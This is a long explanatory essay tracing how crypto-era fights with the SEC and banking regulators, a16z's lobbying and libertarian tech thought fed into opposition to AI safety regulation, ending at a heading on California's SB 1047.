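# How cryptocurrency and libertarian tech communities shape opposition to AI safety regulation

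## The fight over crypto regulation and who fought it

Many of the investors, lawyers and lobbyists who now oppose US rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spent the early 2020s fighting US rules for cryptocurrency. Their opponent then was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock and bond markets. Now they face legislators, researchers and advocacy groups who want AI safety regulation, meaning rules that require developers of powerful AI to test for, report on or guard against severe harm. The technologies and dangers differ, but both disputes reflect a suspicion of government that parts of Silicon Valley held long before either began.

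### Tokens and securities

A cryptoasset, or token, is a digital record of value on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep at once. In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the appeals judge Thomas Ambro (2025) explains that every participant in a blockchain holds the full chain of transactions. A bank, by contrast, holds the only authoritative copy of its ledger. Software rules determine which new transactions the network accepts, so the system needs no bank as an intermediary. Under Bitcoin's rules, computers use enormous processing power to compete to solve a hard computational problem, and the first to solve it earns new bitcoins. Programs that run on top of a blockchain can issue their own tokens. Some are used to pay for a service, some carry votes in a project, and some represent ownership of another asset.

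A great deal of money depends on whether US law counts a token as a security, the legal category that covers stocks and bonds, because the duties in securities law don't apply to tokens outside that category. Congress passed the main securities laws in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, and centered them on disclosure. A company that sells securities to the public must generally register them and publish the facts an investor would need. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities must also register, keep records, allow inspections and control their conflicts of interest.

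The securities statutes list dozens of instruments, including the "investment contract", which the Supreme Court defined in 1946 in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Under the Howey test, an investment contract is an investment of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profits from the efforts of others. Things people buy to use or consume fall outside it. Tokens are hard to classify because people buy them both to use and to make a profit.

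In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc*, the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla (2024) used SOL, the coin of the Solana blockchain, as one of her examples. According to the SEC's complaint, the company behind Solana, Solana Labs, sold coins to early investors for over $23 million, announced that it would spend the proceeds on building the network, set aside 12.5% of the first coins for its founders, and destroyed some coins to support the price. The SEC argued that anyone who bought SOL would reasonably expect to profit from the company's work. The trading platform Coinbase answered that an investment contract requires a contract, and that a person who buys SOL from a stranger on an exchange receives no promise from Solana Labs.

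### Regulation by enforcement: the Coinbase case

"Regulation by enforcement" is the complaint that an agency makes policy by suing companies instead of first writing clear rules. From 2017 the SEC applied the Howey test to tokens mostly in enforcement actions. Some of its own commissioners objected, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a release that the SEC issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Critics could also cite statements by Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden. Ambro lists several. In May 2021 Gensler told Congress that "only Congress" could really bring investor protection to the crypto exchanges. By August he saw "a lot of clarity" in existing law, and in October 2023 he said that the vast majority of cryptoassets likely met the test.

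Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets, and some of its arguments were hard to dismiss. Disclosure law was written for companies with managers, but a mature blockchain network may have nobody who could file the forms. Custody rules require brokers to have possession or control of customers' securities, and SEC staff generally did not accept that holding a token's private key, the password that moves it, was enough. People also use tokens to pay network fees and to vote, which would be harder if every transfer had to go through a registered broker.

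The SEC sued Coinbase before answering the petition. In its announcement of 6 June 2023, a few months after the exchange FTX collapsed, the SEC (2023) alleged that Coinbase had made billions of dollars by combining the functions of an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering any of them. It also objected to Coinbase's staking programme, in which the company pools customers' tokens, commits them to validating transactions and passes on part of the reward. "You simply can't ignore the rules because you don't like them," said the agency's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal. In December the SEC denied the petition in a single paragraph.

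Coinbase asked the court to dismiss the suit, and on 27 March 2024 Failla mostly refused. The company had invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a significant part of the economy. She replied that the crypto industry was too small to trigger the doctrine, and that the SEC was using a power it had held for decades. Coinbase had also argued that it never got fair notice, but in 2016 it had published a guide to securities law for blockchain tokens that explained the Howey test, and in 2019 it had helped found a council that assessed tokens against that test. Failla wrote that the company "can hardly claim to have lacked notice". She dismissed only the claim about Coinbase's wallet app. Because the case was at an early stage, she had to take the SEC's allegations as true, so her ruling did not decide whether Coinbase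 had broken the law.

The company did better in its separate challenge over the petition. On 13 January 2025 Ambro and two colleagues held that the SEC had no duty to write crypto rules but did have to explain its refusal, and that its paragraph of reasons was "vacuous". Judge Stephanos Bibas added a concurring opinion that closely echoed the industry's case. He wrote that the SEC insists its old rules apply to crypto but "refuses to spell out how", and then sues companies one at a time. He thought this raised a constitutional problem of notice, but did not decide the question. The objection to regulation by enforcement was thus more effective as a complaint about the SEC's conduct than as a defence against its lawsuit.

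The change of administration ended the SEC's case against Coinbase. Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift* records that the trial court allowed Coinbase an early appeal on 7 January 2025, but the appeal was never decided. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, and the next day the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force to write a crypto framework. On 27 February the agency dropped the suit. Advisor Perspectives (2025), drawing on the company's statements, reported that the dismissal was with prejudice, meaning the SEC cannot file the case again, and that Coinbase paid no fine and changed nothing in its business. Coinbase's chief legal officer called this "righting a major wrong" in a blog post that Weiss and Schwartz (2025) quoted in Fortune. The SEC (2025), however, said it dismissed the case to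 help its reform of crypto policy and "not on any assessment of the merits".

In March 2026 the SEC issued guidance that sorted cryptoassets into five categories, four of which are not securities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Paul Atkins, by then the SEC's chairman, spoke the same day at a summit of The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Status of Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws*. A later commission can withdraw such guidance, so the industry also wanted a statute. Its bill, the Clarity Act, would have given most of the oversight to the CFTC, a far smaller agency than the SEC, which critics saw as a way to avoid scrutiny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). On 15 September 2026 a procedural vote to take up the bill failed in the Senate, 49 to 50, according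 to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

Before that vote, Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, told NPR, "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated." Opponents of AI safety bills seldom talk like this. The journalist George Packer, interviewed in May 2026 for Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA*, said that crypto investors had wanted to know where the lines were, while on the rest of technology policy the Trump administration worked to keep government from interfering. The complaint about regulation by enforcement fits AI badly in its original form, because a bill that spells out a developer's duties in advance is roughly what Coinbase said it was missing. To use the complaint against such a bill, an opponent has to argue that its wording is so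 vague that prosecutors and judges will write the real rules afterwards.

### The organisations

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. The firm led an investment round in Coinbase in 2013, raised its first crypto fund in 2018, and has since invested heavily in AI. In policy debates it claims to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups, whose interests it says differ from those of the largest companies. Coinbase opened in 2012 as a simple way to send and receive bitcoin. By the time the SEC sued it, Coinbase was the largest US trading platform for cryptoassets, with more than 108 million customers. Andreessen joined Coinbase's board in 2020.

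The trade groups include the Blockchain Association, the Crypto Council for Innovation and The Digital Chamber. Coin Center, a research and advocacy non-profit, works on the civil-liberties side of crypto regulation. The Crypto Council, the investment firm Paradigm, the Satoshi Action Fund and the Texas Blockchain Council filed briefs supporting Coinbase in the petition case, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general.

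Libertarian and free-market think tanks make up the last group: the Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Some take corporate donations. But they argue against regulation across many industries, and most were doing so before Bitcoin existed. A think tank that opposes both crypto rules and AI rules may therefore be applying a view it already held.

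### Strands of libertarian tech thought

Packer told Fresh Air that libertarianism has always been Silicon Valley's default politics, though in a soft form that went along with support for immigration, abortion rights and gay marriage. He said it hardened for some leaders because of a revolt by younger progressive staff and the Biden administration's pressure over monopoly, money laundering in crypto and AI safety testing. Complaints of debanking, the closing or refusal of bank accounts allegedly under pressure from regulators, date from the same years. The written doctrines are more specific than this mood, and they conflict with one another.

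The oldest of these communities is the cypherpunks, programmers who gathered around a mailing list in 1992 and hoped to use encryption to protect individuals from the state. Timothy May, in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), predicted that cryptography would transform governments' ability to tax and control economic life. Eric Hughes, in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), added that nobody can shut down software once it has spread widely enough. Bitcoin grew out of this community, as did much of the legal argument that publishing code is a form of speech. The cypherpunk manifestos don't discuss AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control, but Hughes's point also applies to AI models that anyone can download. Defenders of such models see it as a protection against censorship, while safety researchers see it as the reason to test a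 model before its release, since no one can recall it later. Wei Dai, a cypherpunk whose digital money proposal is cited in the Bitcoin white paper, later wrote at length about the dangers of AI.

The idea of "permissionless innovation" comes from policy scholars. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear, through courts, consumer protection and insurance. He makes an exception where someone can show a compelling case of serious harm, and the dispute over AI is about whether that exception applies. Someone who believes a model could help kill a million people can accept Thierer's principle and still want the model tested first. Thierer finds the catastrophic scenarios too speculative to justify controls on development.

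Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is much angrier. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents, and he calls deaths caused by holding it back a form of murder. His list of enemy ideas includes existential risk, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. In an essay a few months earlier, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, since software is not alive and has no desires. People who worry about AI risk usually reply that a system can pursue a goal destructively without being alive. Andreessen is less libertarian about state power than his heroes Hayek and Friedman. He attacks central planning but also wants American military strength and a government that helps its companies beat China in AI.

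Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Its name mocks effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Its best-known voice, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with the pseudonymous "Bayeslord", argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology are such systems, and that attempts to steer them from above will fail or do harm. Verdon and Bayeslord profess no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Adherents of the other strands deny or discount the danger that AI will displace humanity, whereas e/acc in its purest form does not count displacement as plainly bad. Andreessen listed the Beff Jezos account among the "patron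 saints" in his manifesto, but his own case for AI is about benefits to people.

### What AI safety rules ask of developers

AI safety laws and bills mostly address the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Coverage usually depends on training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model), cost or the developer's revenue. The mildest common requirement is a safety plan, in which the developer states which severe harms it checks for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a plan and report critical safety incidents to the state, ordinarily within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires testing, including attempts to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. President Biden's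 executive order of October 2023 told developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Some proposals go further and add liability, which lets victims or a state attorney general sue when a model causes harm, or licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included both in a framework in September 2023. Licensing conflicts most directly with permissionless innovation, and opponents often argue as though every AI bill required it, though most bills that have come close to passing do not.

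The AI bills' plans, reports and inspections resemble what securities law requires of a stock exchange, which helps explain why people who had fought the SEC found the bills familiar. Libertarians can object to token disclosures on the grounds that buyers choose to buy tokens and adults should be free to gamble with their own savings. That objection is weaker against AI safety rules, which are largely meant to protect people who neither bought anything nor agreed to the risk, because most libertarian theories allow laws that prevent harm to third parties.

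### What can carry over, and how to tell

Arguments, people, money and alliances can pass from one policy fight to another. Evidence that they passed from crypto to AI could be the same person working in both fights, the same text appearing in both sets of documents, or a participant saying that the crypto fight led to the AI fight. Complaints about vague rules from both crypto and AI firms prove little, since all kinds of regulated companies make them. Even the better evidence can mislead, because shared wording may have an older common source and participants have reasons to tell a flattering story about why they changed sides. Money is the hardest to trace, because a firm like a16z holds stakes in both industries and its donation to a candidate doesn't show which one it was meant to help.

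The political strategist Chris Lehane is a direct personal link between a crypto company and an AI company. He joined Coinbase's board in the summer of 2024, and that October Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* identified him as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs. But he had earlier worked in Bill Clinton's White House and run policy for Airbnb, so the methods he brought to AI may have come as much from battles over holiday lets as from crypto.

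His career also fits the rival explanation that any industry facing rules lobbies this way, and crypto just happened to come first. Charles Duhigg, who investigated tech money for The New Yorker in 2024, leans towards this explanation. He writes that the tech industry now wields its power "as previous corporate special interests have", a passage quoted in KQED's *How Silicon Valley Became the ‘New Lobbying Monster’*. But he finds the crypto effort unusual in its scale and bluntness. By his count, which Axios repeats, crypto companies gave almost half of all corporate donations to political action committees in the 2024 cycle. A former Coinbase employee told him that the industry's main committee, Fairshake, had almost no interest in explaining how crypto works.

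The Coinbase case gives the rival explanation some support. The major questions doctrine grew out of fights over tobacco, and business groups and Republican-led states developed it further in disputes over power plants and student loans before Coinbase tried to apply it to tokens. Eugene Scalia, who argued the petition case for the company, was already known for challenging financial regulators on behalf of business groups. Crypto was borrowing from older industries, and AI companies could have done the same without its help. An argument that crypto had a specific influence has to rest on things that the tobacco and electricity industries could not have supplied: legal claims about code and computing, a political committee that the same donors copied for AI, or an alliance with one party that formed over tokens and lasted when the subject changed to AI.

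## Debanking and the White House AI meetings of 2024

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has given the clearest statement that the crypto fight led to the AI fight. On the firm's podcast in September 2025, he described a meeting with the Biden administration. He said very powerful people there believed that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI and that the government should keep those companies under tight control. He said this was the most alarming thing the firm had heard from the administration, and that it followed "an incredibly alarming series of events" in crypto. All of this, he said, led the firm to build up its AI policy team (a16z, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*).

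A participant's explanation is stronger evidence than a similarity between two sets of arguments. But McCune is a lobbyist describing his employer's motives, and his explanation depends on what regulators did to crypto companies' banking and what officials said in a private meeting, both of which outsiders can only partly check.

### Operation Choke Point 2.0

During the Biden years, crypto founders complained that banks were closing their accounts or refusing to open them, and blamed federal regulators. Critics called the alleged campaign Operation Choke Point 2.0. The original Operation Choke Point began in 2013, when the Obama administration's Justice Department and bank regulators pressed banks over customers they regarded as high-risk, such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that it had ended the programme.

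The House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff give the most detailed official version of the new allegation in *Operation Chokepoint 2.0* (2025). They accuse four agencies of coordinating to keep crypto out of the banking system: the SEC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

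The staff describe pressure that supervisors can usually apply without issuing an order. Once supervisors treat a type of customer as high-risk, a bank has to keep documenting that the account is legal and faces a severe penalty if it gets this wrong, so dropping the customer is often cheaper. Supervisors could also object to a lawful customer because of "reputation risk", the danger that the relationship would make the bank look bad. Federal law doesn't require a bank to explain why it closes an account, and it forbids the bank to reveal that it has reported the customer's activity as suspicious. A founder who loses an account therefore can't easily tell whether the bank suspected money laundering, wanted to avoid the paperwork or had heard from a regulator.

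Nathan McCauley, who runs the crypto firm Anchorage Digital, told the Senate Banking Committee about one such closure. In June 2023, a bank that Anchorage had used for over two years gave the company thirty days' notice because the bank was not comfortable with the transactions of Anchorage's crypto clients. This is a clear case of debanking, but McCauley doesn't mention any request from a regulator in the testimony that the House staff quote.

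The best evidence for the allegation comes from FDIC documents. The agency first released 25 "pause" letters that its supervisors had sent to 24 institutions interested in crypto. In February 2025, two days before a court deadline, the FDIC (2025) published 175 documents with a statement by its acting chairman, Travis Hill. He wrote that the banks' requests had "almost universally" met resistance. Supervisors repeatedly asked for more information, left banks waiting months for an answer, or told them to pause, suspend or stop expanding their crypto work. The vast majority of banks, he wrote, "simply stopped trying". Hill was not a neutral reader, since he had criticised the policy before he took over the agency, but the written instructions to pause leave little room for interpretation.

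However, Hill's review covered banks that wanted to offer crypto products and services themselves. Telling a bank to pause its own crypto product is different from telling it to close a crypto company's account, let alone the founder's personal account. The letters are strong evidence that the FDIC obstructed banks' entry into crypto, but much weaker evidence for the account closures that made "debanking" a political issue.

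The other agencies' published policies also mostly concern banks' crypto activities. In August 2022 the Federal Reserve told banks to notify it before starting such activities. In January 2023 it said that issuing tokens on open networks was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices". The OCC required national banks to get a letter of non-objection before they began. The House staff argue that such steps amounted to a ban in practice.

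In a joint statement in January 2023, weeks after FTX collapsed, the three banking agencies warned about possible runs on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value. They also said that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. The House staff quote this sentence and reply that the rest of the statement left banks in limbo. Their objection is reasonable, since a bank that had seen how supervisors treated crypto proposals would probably give that more weight than a general assurance.

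The staff's headline number has weaker support. They write that the pressure led to the debanking of "at least 30" entities and individuals. The footnote's only source is an interview that Marc Andreessen, an investor and Coinbase board member, gave to Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024, a year before the figure appeared as a congressional finding.

The Trump administration issued a "fair banking" policy in August 2025. On 1 December, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said that the House report "confirms what many have long suspected" (OCC, 2025). His agency had by then stopped using reputation risk as a supervisory tool and was investigating alleged debanking by large banks, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *From Operation Chokepoint 2.0 to Fair Banking* (2025). Gould and the House staff were political opponents of the policy they condemned, and neither was acting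 as a court. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that regulators discouraged banks from the crypto business through private letters and long delays. It doesn't establish that anyone in government ordered banks to close founders' accounts.

Even the narrower claim worries people outside crypto, because it concerns how much officials can do without publishing a rule. Paul Grewal, Coinbase's chief legal officer, told the House committee in February 2025 that "any legal American industry could be next".

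### What Andreessen and Horowitz say officials told them

By then Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had been saying for months that AI would be targeted next. They met Biden officials in May 2024 and described the conversations in a July podcast endorsing Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that they gave three main reasons for the endorsement: a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which Andreessen called "the final straw"; crypto, where they accused the SEC of "going outside the law using the administrative state" to crush an industry; and AI.

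Their complaint about AI began with Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies. He also said the partners had argued to White House officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its applications, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who said he was quoting them verbatim, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics for AI.

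In November, Andreessen complained to Rogan about both debanking and the AI meetings. The House staff cite this interview for their count of debanked founders. Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024) reproduces its best-known exchange, in which Rogan asked what one does after leaving a meeting like that and Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump."

Andreessen gave his fullest account in a December interview with the journalist Bari Weiss for The Free Press, in which he and his wife were small early investors. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). In the main passage, quoted by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026), he recalled officials saying that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and that AI startups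 were "not going to be allowed to exist". By his account, they also said the government would wrap the big companies in "a government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did.

The accounts from a16z differ on whether officials expected only a few companies to build large AI models or intended to bring that about. In July 2024, Horowitz said officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". The critic Mike Masnick, who quotes the remark at length, is scathing about both Horowitz and Andreessen in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). McCune's 2025 version adds that, because few companies could compete, the government needed to lock those few down. In Andreessen's interviews with Rogan and Weiss, officials intend to create such a market by shutting startups out. The most capable models cost so much to train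 that many people expected few companies to build them, and an official could hold that view without wanting to ban anyone.

A forecast could easily have come across as a threat. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, says people often tell him not to worry about a proposed framework because it applies to only three or five companies. He thinks they mean to reassure him, but his firm wants startups to compete at the frontier, so to him it sounds like a plan for an AI industry without them.

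### What officials replied

No former official has given a detailed public reply about the meetings. The closest is Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). In Klein's summary of what Buchanan had told him, the administration had done very little to hold AI back, had kept everything voluntary, and had asked only for safety data. Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He was defending the administration's policy, so his answer doesn't establish what one of his colleagues may have said in a meeting with two investors.

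Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contradicted Andreessen more directly. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Weiss asked him about Andreessen's claim in a later interview. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies and had never heard anything like that. He can speak only for meetings he attended, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three protected companies, which gives him a reason to deny that such a plan existed.

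The administration's published policy was milder than the one Andreessen described. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explains that the executive order required safety tests before release. The order did not limit the number of developers or require a licence. Perault himself says that support for open source, meaning models anyone can download and modify, was already growing at the end of the Biden administration. A government that wanted only two or three companies, under its control, would probably not have encouraged open source.

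Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, however, had already proposed licensing in 2023, and Perault recalls that parts of the AI industry wanted it too, along with an international regime modelled on nuclear regulation. a16z therefore did not invent the threat, and investors who had followed these proposals had some reason to take a careless remark seriously.

Beyond this, the public record doesn't show who said what. Horowitz said the officials the partners met included Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. But he didn't attribute the disputed remarks to any of them, and nobody has published minutes or a recording. McCune, who works for the partners, backs their account, saying he was in the room and that everything they have said about it is "a hundred percent true and accurate".

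The meetings can't explain why Andreessen opposes AI regulation, because he opposed it a year earlier. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, and Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that people "freaking out" about AI had never tried to make the positive case. The meetings may explain why he turned that opinion into an endorsement and a lobbying operation, though by his own account the deciding factor was a tax proposal.

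### a16z's policy team

Some of a16z's policy staff came from crypto, as one would expect if crypto prepared the firm for the AI fight. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, was previously chief risk and compliance officer at cLabs, a company working on the crypto payments platform Celo. But a16z's biography of him also lists more than a decade at the Justice Department, where he ran the section on asset forfeiture and money laundering, and senior risk jobs at Bank of America and Capital One. He oversaw the prosecutions of HSBC and BNP Paribas for offences that included violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which the House staff discuss in explaining why banks drop customers.

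Perault worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019 and then directed a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina, according to his own account and CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026). He joined a16z in November 2024. He says governments rushed to regulate AI because politicians felt they had acted too late on Facebook and saw AI as a chance to do better. He thinks they acted in good faith, which is very different from Andreessen's account of the same people.

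McCune was already working for the firm when the meetings took place, so they can't have led to the creation of its government affairs operation, but they may have led to its expansion into AI. In the same interview, he also attributes the expansion to the need for opponents of regulation to catch up with a decade of well-funded advocacy by effective altruists. His influence has since grown. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026 White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly called him before anyone else outside government about moves that could affect AI companies.

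The firm has also hired officials from Democratic administrations. Anne Neuberger, formerly one of Biden's top cybersecurity officials, joined in August 2025, according to Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, endorsed Andreessen's story about the meetings and held it against the AI company Anthropic that Biden's AI staff had gone to work there.

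People inside a16z also applied ideas from crypto policy to AI. Perault says he learned from a16z's crypto practice that regulation has to separate good actors from bad ones. McCune says people who want to rewrite securities law in general attach their ideas to crypto bills because those bills are advancing. In the same way, he says, people who failed to pass laws on privacy or online content now try to pass them as AI laws. Both lessons came from crypto, though any lobbyist could have learned the second from almost any popular bill.

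### The Little Tech Agenda

The firm published its political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*, on 5 July 2024, less than two weeks before the partners endorsed Trump. In it, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) write that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to startups. They promise to back politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or positions on other issues.

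Their main argument is about regulatory capture. They say successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting governments to adopt rules that newcomers can't meet. This can happen without corruption. McCune compares a five-person startup in a garage with a company that has a thousand-person compliance team, and Perault says many of the firm's startups don't have a general counsel. An audit requirement that takes both companies the same amount of work is a nuisance to the larger one but may put the startup out of business. In July 2023 several large AI companies negotiated voluntary commitments with the White House. Perault points out that smaller developers and companies not yet founded were not represented.

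Supporters of AI safety rules usually reply that their bills exempt small companies, and that a startup that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a lawyer. Perault answers that a threshold still burdens the few startups that grow large enough to challenge the leaders, and that competition needs those startups most. That is a reasonable argument for light duties and gradual thresholds, but it doesn't show that a company with a dangerous model should have no duties because it is new.

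Masnick doubts that the label is sincere, since Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies. Perault says the agenda does not favour or oppose companies based on their size, and that a16z works with whoever agrees with it on a given issue. The firm first opposed the large companies that favoured licensing, and later joined others in asking for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

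### "Regulate use, not development"

Under the agenda, the law should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how models are built. Perault says the firm held this position before he arrived, but he has made the fullest case for it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) starts with how the law treats tools. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, prosecutors charge the attacker, and lawmakers don't write rules for hammer factories. He argues that Congress likewise left the protocols behind websites and email alone, and the law was enforced against people who used them illegally.

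He then argues that laws on AI development don't prevent misuse, because a criminal can still use a model for fraud after its developer has filed every required document. To protect people from fraud, discrimination or the sharing of intimate images without consent, he says, lawmakers should target those acts, most of which are already illegal with or without AI. Prosecutors may need training and money to build cases involving AI. He would support new laws only where there is evidence of a new risk and the benefits exceed the costs.

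Perault's best example is Colorado, whose AI law made companies work out whether they were using AI in a "high-risk" way and, if so, carry out impact assessments to look for bias. During a special session in 2025, legislators considered an alternative that would only have made it illegal to use AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination law. Perault prefers this because it targets the harm directly and spares small companies the paperwork. His argument is persuasive for discrimination, at least where victims can find out what happened to them, because courts know how to handle such claims and compensation can repair much of the damage.

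In the September 2025 interview, Perault said that existing law primarily covers the harms people fear, though "probably not exclusively". The interviewer, Erik Torenberg, asked whether future AI could be so dangerous that rules on use would no longer be enough. Perault said that was conceivable, and that existing law is a good place to start but "probably not where we end". For new risks, he pointed to the idea of marginal risk, which his colleague Martin Casado has set out. Under this idea, policy should respond to the danger that AI adds beyond what existed without it. The dispute with AI safety advocates is thus partly about when to act and how much evidence of danger should be required first.

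### Harms that no court can undo

Perault also responds to the most obvious objection, that his approach deals with harm only after it happens. He says that this is how the legal system works, and that people would be appalled if the state predicted who might commit a crime and acted against them in advance. He adds that rules on development probably wouldn't prevent the harm and would certainly burden startups.

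The comparison with predicting crime doesn't suit AI models, because they don't have a person's right not to be punished for what they might do. Governments routinely demand evidence about products before anyone is hurt. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker has to get its design certified. Carmakers also have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, and those standards haven't outlawed cars. This weakens Horowitz's analogy. He told his podcast audience that regulating AI for fear of future models was like outlawing cars because somebody might build one that does 500 miles an hour.

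Punishment after the fact also works only if someone is left to punish and the penalty can deter them. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when lawsuits control a risk well and when regulation does it better. Lawsuits have an advantage where companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and they cost little when nothing goes wrong. Both points favour a16z. But lawsuits fail where the harm is larger than the wrongdoer can pay for, or where the wrongdoer is likely to escape. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen that killed a million people, murder law would apply in full but be nearly useless, because no court could compensate the dead and a person willing to kill on that scale may not fear prison. The developer would be the only party that the law could have made address the danger in advance.

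In September 2025 Torenberg said that bioterrorism and cyberattacks seemed "very far away". His judgement about cyberattacks was soon out of date. In 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of its model Mythos. The model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk, and the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, Platformer reports. The preview is also some evidence against Perault's view that acting in advance probably won't work, because it let people learn what the model could do and argue about who else should get it before any general release.

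### Official discretion over AI

Crypto investors brought to this debate a reason to distrust the officials who would check AI in advance. In its strongest form, their argument applies the lesson of the FDIC's letters to AI licensing. If an agency can delay a lawful business indefinitely without publishing a rule, the business has little to challenge in court and may run out of money while it waits. Licensing frontier models would give some agency this power over AI. If only a few companies held licences, officials could influence everyone who used AI by pressuring those companies, much as they could influence crypto companies through their banks.

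This is a serious objection to licensing. It is much weaker against a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents, because developers wouldn't need permission to build or release a model. The banks' trouble came from supervisors' private requests and silence. A statute with clear duties and a right of appeal would have helped them, and it is hard to see why one would hurt AI developers.

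In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, "effectively creating a licensing regime", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic took down its Fable and Mythos models. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had by then left his post, publicly objected, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). At the end of June, Masnick wrote that a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, had said nothing, though Trump, whom they had supported, was doing what they had accused Biden of planning. Masnick concluded that they had always cared more about access than policy. In their 2024 podcast, they complained that Biden wouldn't meet them and that the SEC's Gary Gensler had turned down at least half a dozen requests, and they spoke warmly of a three-hour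 dinner with Trump.

Their silence fits Masnick's explanation, but they may also have thought they would get further by objecting in private. Either way, the episode supports part of their original warning. Anthropic's models returned after technical talks about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The Commerce Department led the talks, and the Treasury's chief information officer and the National Security Agency took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials had gained a say over which models Americans could use, even though Congress had not passed a licensing law. Blocking AI safety bills had therefore not protected developers from the kind of official discretion that crypto companies complained about.

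## California's AI safety bill SB 1047

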